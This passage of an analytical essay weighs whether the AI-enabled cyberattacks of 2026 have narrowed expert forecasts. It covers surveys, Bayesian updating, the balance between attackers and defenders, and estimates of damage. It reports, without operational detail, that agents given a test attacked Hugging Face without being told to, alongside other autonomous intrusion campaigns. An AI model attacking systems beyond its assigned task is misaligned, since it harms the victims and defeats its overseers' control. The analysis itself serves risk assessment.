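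An investor's working assumption also has a different purpose from a forecast. A fund that could lose a great deal in a crisis may sensibly prepare for one even if it thinks the probability is below one in three. But Bridgewater, unlike most people who sign public warnings, loses money if it is badly wrong in either direction, because protection against a crisis is expensive in years when none occurs.

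Attar and Habib also wrote that attackers were not yet widely using fully autonomous attacks and that a human usually remained involved, which counts against the most alarmed view.

*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, an Axios column by VandeHei and Allen (2026), brought the estimate to a wider audience. They had spoken to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, including AI enthusiasts and fierce critics. All of them expected constant and highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months. VandeHei and Allen wrote that they were not making a forecast themselves. The leaders could all be wrong in the same way if they talk to the same colleagues and read the same reports. Some also have a commercial interest. One person the column quotes by name is the chief executive of Booz Allen, which earns money from cyber defence.

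The column called the American outages in mid-November a mild preview of what experts feared. At least eight systems failed between 12 and 17 November, according to The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026), but the known causes were not attacks. A software bug dating from July contributed to Microsoft's outage, and a flood of network traffic overwhelmed old equipment at the Federal Aviation Administration, which then grounded flights nationwide. VandeHei and Allen thought organisations' efforts to secure their systems had caused most of the failures.

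If they are right, a forecast of the harm from AI should include the outages but count them separately from attacks. The more flaws AI finds, the more patches there are that could go wrong. A supplier that rushes out a faulty patch could stop Marlow's orders for a day without any criminal being involved.

### Have the incidents narrowed the range?

Many people now think that the events of 2026 have narrowed the range of predictions a reasonable person can make. The argument for this has four premises:

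1. In 2025, informed people gave very different answers to the questions about AI and cyberattacks.
2. The events of 2026 were much more likely if some of those answers were right than if others were.
3. The evidence about these events is reliable enough to change a reasonable person's mind.
4. No equally wide disagreement has replaced the old one.

Experts in 2025 disagreed widely on some questions, including AI running an intrusion alone and who would benefit. Estimates varied even on fairly narrow technical questions. Forecasters in the Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts* gave an average chance of 39%, with a range from 20% to 55%, that a model would score above 30% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, so 30% on a test of this kind no longer looks demanding. However, the best-known sceptics and critics gave no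 figures for damage in 2025, so there was no clear range of estimates that later events could have narrowed.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how likely each side thought the event was. Suppose that in 2025 a sceptic put the chance of AI agents breaking into real companies by the end of 2026, without a person directing each step, at 5%, and a worried expert put it at 60%. The break-ins were 12 times as likely on the expert's view, so someone who had thought both views equally plausible should now give the expert's view a probability of about 92%.

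A year without a disaster is much less informative. Suppose one person thinks the chance of a destabilising attack is 5% a year and another agrees with Bridgewater's 33%:

- The chance of a quiet year is 95% on the first view and 67% on the second.
- After one quiet year, someone who began undecided should put 59% on the first view.
- After five quiet years in a row, they should put 85% on it.

A disaster would be almost seven times as likely on the second view as on the first, so even one would quickly change experts' minds. Until one happens, the evidence can narrow predictions about what AI can do much faster than predictions about catastrophes.

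The main objection to the third premise is that AI companies supply much of the evidence and benefit when people believe their products are powerful. They reported the 2025 attacks, and they publish many of the test results and issue many of the warnings. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 companies that signed a letter calling for a surge in AI-powered defence, which several of the signatories sell (Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*).

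This objection was strong at the end of 2025 but is much weaker now. Hugging Face reported a break-in by an AI agent before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Fagerland and Reuters documented the campaign against online shops without relying on an AI company, and Taiwan's government confirmed that agents had attacked it. AISI is a government body, although it needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models without safeguards. Researchers can test open-weight models without anyone's permission.

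AI company leaders have also forecast progress better than many people assume. Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030, scored a range of predictions against the following 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated its speed (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). When leaders said that something would happen within six months, it tended to take six to 18. This record is a reason to take their predictions about AI's abilities seriously, but it doesn't test their predictions of harm.

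The fourth premise is the hardest to check, because nobody has asked the same people the same questions about cyberattacks before and after the events. The 2025 survey by Potter and colleagues went mainly to people in security, the worm survey had at most 21 respondents at a time, and LEAP draws on AI experts. Differences between their results could come from the respondents or the wording rather than a change in expectations.

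When LEAP repeated a broader question about AI's impact in spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact than they had nine months earlier (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A higher average does not mean that forecasters agree more. In LEAP's first surveys, differences between experts made up only about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest, so even complete agreement on the central estimates would have left a lot of uncertainty (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

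The surveys therefore can't show whether experts' actual predictions have converged, but we can still ask which of the 2025 answers are defensible today.

### Intrusions without a human

Agents have now planned and carried out intrusions into real companies, so it is no longer reasonable to say that AI can only assist a human hacker, or that models lose track partway through any long attack. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had given its agents a test to complete, but nobody had told them to attack another company. This also makes it hard to defend Jánošík's view that AI was far from doing the whole job without a human giving it purpose.

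In May 2025, the NCSC judged a fully automated advanced attack "unlikely" before 2027, which on the standard British government scale means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%. Even if the campaign against online shops or the intrusion at Hugging Face counts as such an attack, the forecast was less wrong than the word "unlikely" may suggest. People who thought such an attack was practically impossible before 2027 made a much bigger mistake.

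Confident predictions that autonomous attacks would replace human hackers by the end of 2026 were also wrong, if Attar and Habib are right that people still take part in most attacks.

It is still unclear how often agents would succeed against a network with an alert security team. Hugging Face had such a team, but that is only one case, and nobody was monitoring Zero Energy's network. Halstead's argument about power grids and other infrastructure also has not been refuted, since no public case shows an agent shutting down a well-protected industrial system.

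### Finding and exploiting flaws

By April 2026, AI models could combine several flaws in one exploit, and by the end of August anyone could download a model that was about as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview. By autumn, it was no longer reasonable to claim that AI was good at finding flaws but unable to turn them into working attacks, or to predict that only a few companies or governments would have this ability for years.

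The evidence so far does not show that attackers exploit most of the flaws AI finds. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had released patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. This was still true in early November, when Horne said that Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

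Bridgewater's finding that zero-day use had doubled could also be true, although it seems to contradict this. If the number of flaws found rises tenfold and the number exploited doubles, exploitation has increased a lot, but more slowly than discovery. Attar and Habib were also writing after a particularly bad October. Part of their analysis uses a catalogue that counts flaws rather than victims, so a new flaw adds one to the total whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand. Some of the increase may come from investigators using AI to spot attacks they would once have missed.

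It is still unclear how much skill a person needs to exploit a new flaw with AI's help, or whether AI can build the elite exploits that a damaging worm would need.

### Attackers and defenders

Most people who gave an opinion in 2026 expected attackers to benefit first. In March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, three prominent figures in security, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, predicted that the next two years would be "insane" because AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that defenders could not use AI as freely as attackers, so automated defences would struggle to keep up.

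Potter and colleagues had similarly noted in 2025 that attackers can tolerate more errors than defenders. At Marlow, somebody would have to check an agent's changes to the order system, and that person's time would limit how quickly Marlow could defend itself.

Defenders did not fix most of the important flaws before attackers caught up, even with the early access that some had hoped would be enough. By November, more than two months after the release of GLM-5.3, developers had fixed 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. AI has still helped defenders produce record numbers of patches.

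Schneier and the National Academies were mainly talking about the longer run, which events in 2026 could not have tested. The average respondent in Potter and colleagues' survey expected rough parity after ten years, but individual answers varied very widely. There is no good reason to think they would vary much less today.

### Damage

Of the more alarmed predictions, the one that seems to have failed most clearly is that disaster would follow almost as soon as attackers had models like these. For more than three months, anyone has been able to download a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, and no known AI attack has done $1 billion of damage. Few named experts had predicted such a disaster with a date and a figure, so its absence is evidence against some of the public alarm more than against any particular forecast. It is very weak evidence against anyone who had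 put the chance at 10% or 20%.

The sceptics were wrong about what AI could do, but this does not show that they were wrong about the damage it would cause. Ability is only one factor in the risk, so it can grow a great deal while losses barely change. A criminal who breaks into a shop still has to make money from it, and a state that could wreck a power grid may have no reason to do so.

The alarmed experts can reply that harm takes time to appear. The hacker who breached more than 100 shops seemed to want to keep access for later use, and some victims will not discover an intrusion for months. The FBI published its 2025 total in April 2026, so figures for the autumn attacks should appear around April 2027. Attar and Habib also pointed out that criminals need time to learn to use new tools.

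This is plausible, but without a deadline people could use it to excuse a failed prediction indefinitely. Several of the 2026 warnings have one. Horne spoke of the coming months, Bridgewater's year ends in November 2027, and the period Axios' sources described ends in May 2028. ZeroFox counted 25% more ransomware and extortion in 2026 than in 2025, but that is not yet the "unprecedented rise" Horne described. If the count is growing no faster by the middle of 2027, the case for a short delay will be much weaker.

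LEAP's median expert expected ordinary losses of between $46 billion and $70 billion in 2031, depending on AI progress, and a forecast of $93 billion was not extreme. AI is already more capable at hacking than the assistant described in the slow-progress scenario, which is a modest reason to favour the higher figures.

### Why the spread on disasters may have widened

Estimates of the chance of a disaster differ far more than the forecasts of ordinary losses.

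| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm survey, median superforecaster | $10 billion worm | 2026 | about 5% |
| Worm survey, median expert | $10 billion worm | 2026 | about 12% |
| LEAP, median expert | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage caused by AI | by 2031 | about 16% |
| Saeri and colleagues | catastrophic harm from AI weapons and cyberattacks | by late 2030 | over 10% |
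| Attar and Habib | economically destabilising attack | to November 2027 | 33% |

LEAP's figure corresponds to about 3% a year and covers many events that don't involve hacking. Bridgewater's figure is about ten times as high, for an event that seems narrower. The gap was smaller in the worm survey's first wave, where the median expert's estimate was between two and three times the median superforecaster's.

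The range of estimates appears to have widened, but the figures are hard to compare. They cover different events, and the 2025 figures are the medians of two groups, while Bridgewater's is one firm's estimate. Some respondents in 2025 may well have given estimates as high as one in three. LEAP's experts also answered before the summer and might give higher numbers now.

Better evidence about AI could nevertheless increase disagreement about disasters. When nobody thought AI could help a small group build a destructive worm, experts could agree that the risk from small groups was low, whatever they thought about those groups' motives. Once small groups have the ability, the forecast depends much more on whether any of them wants to use it. In Halstead and Righetti's report, estimates of willingness for a team of ten experienced hackers ranged from 4% to 90%, and these would become the forecasts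 if such a team were certain to be able to build the worm.
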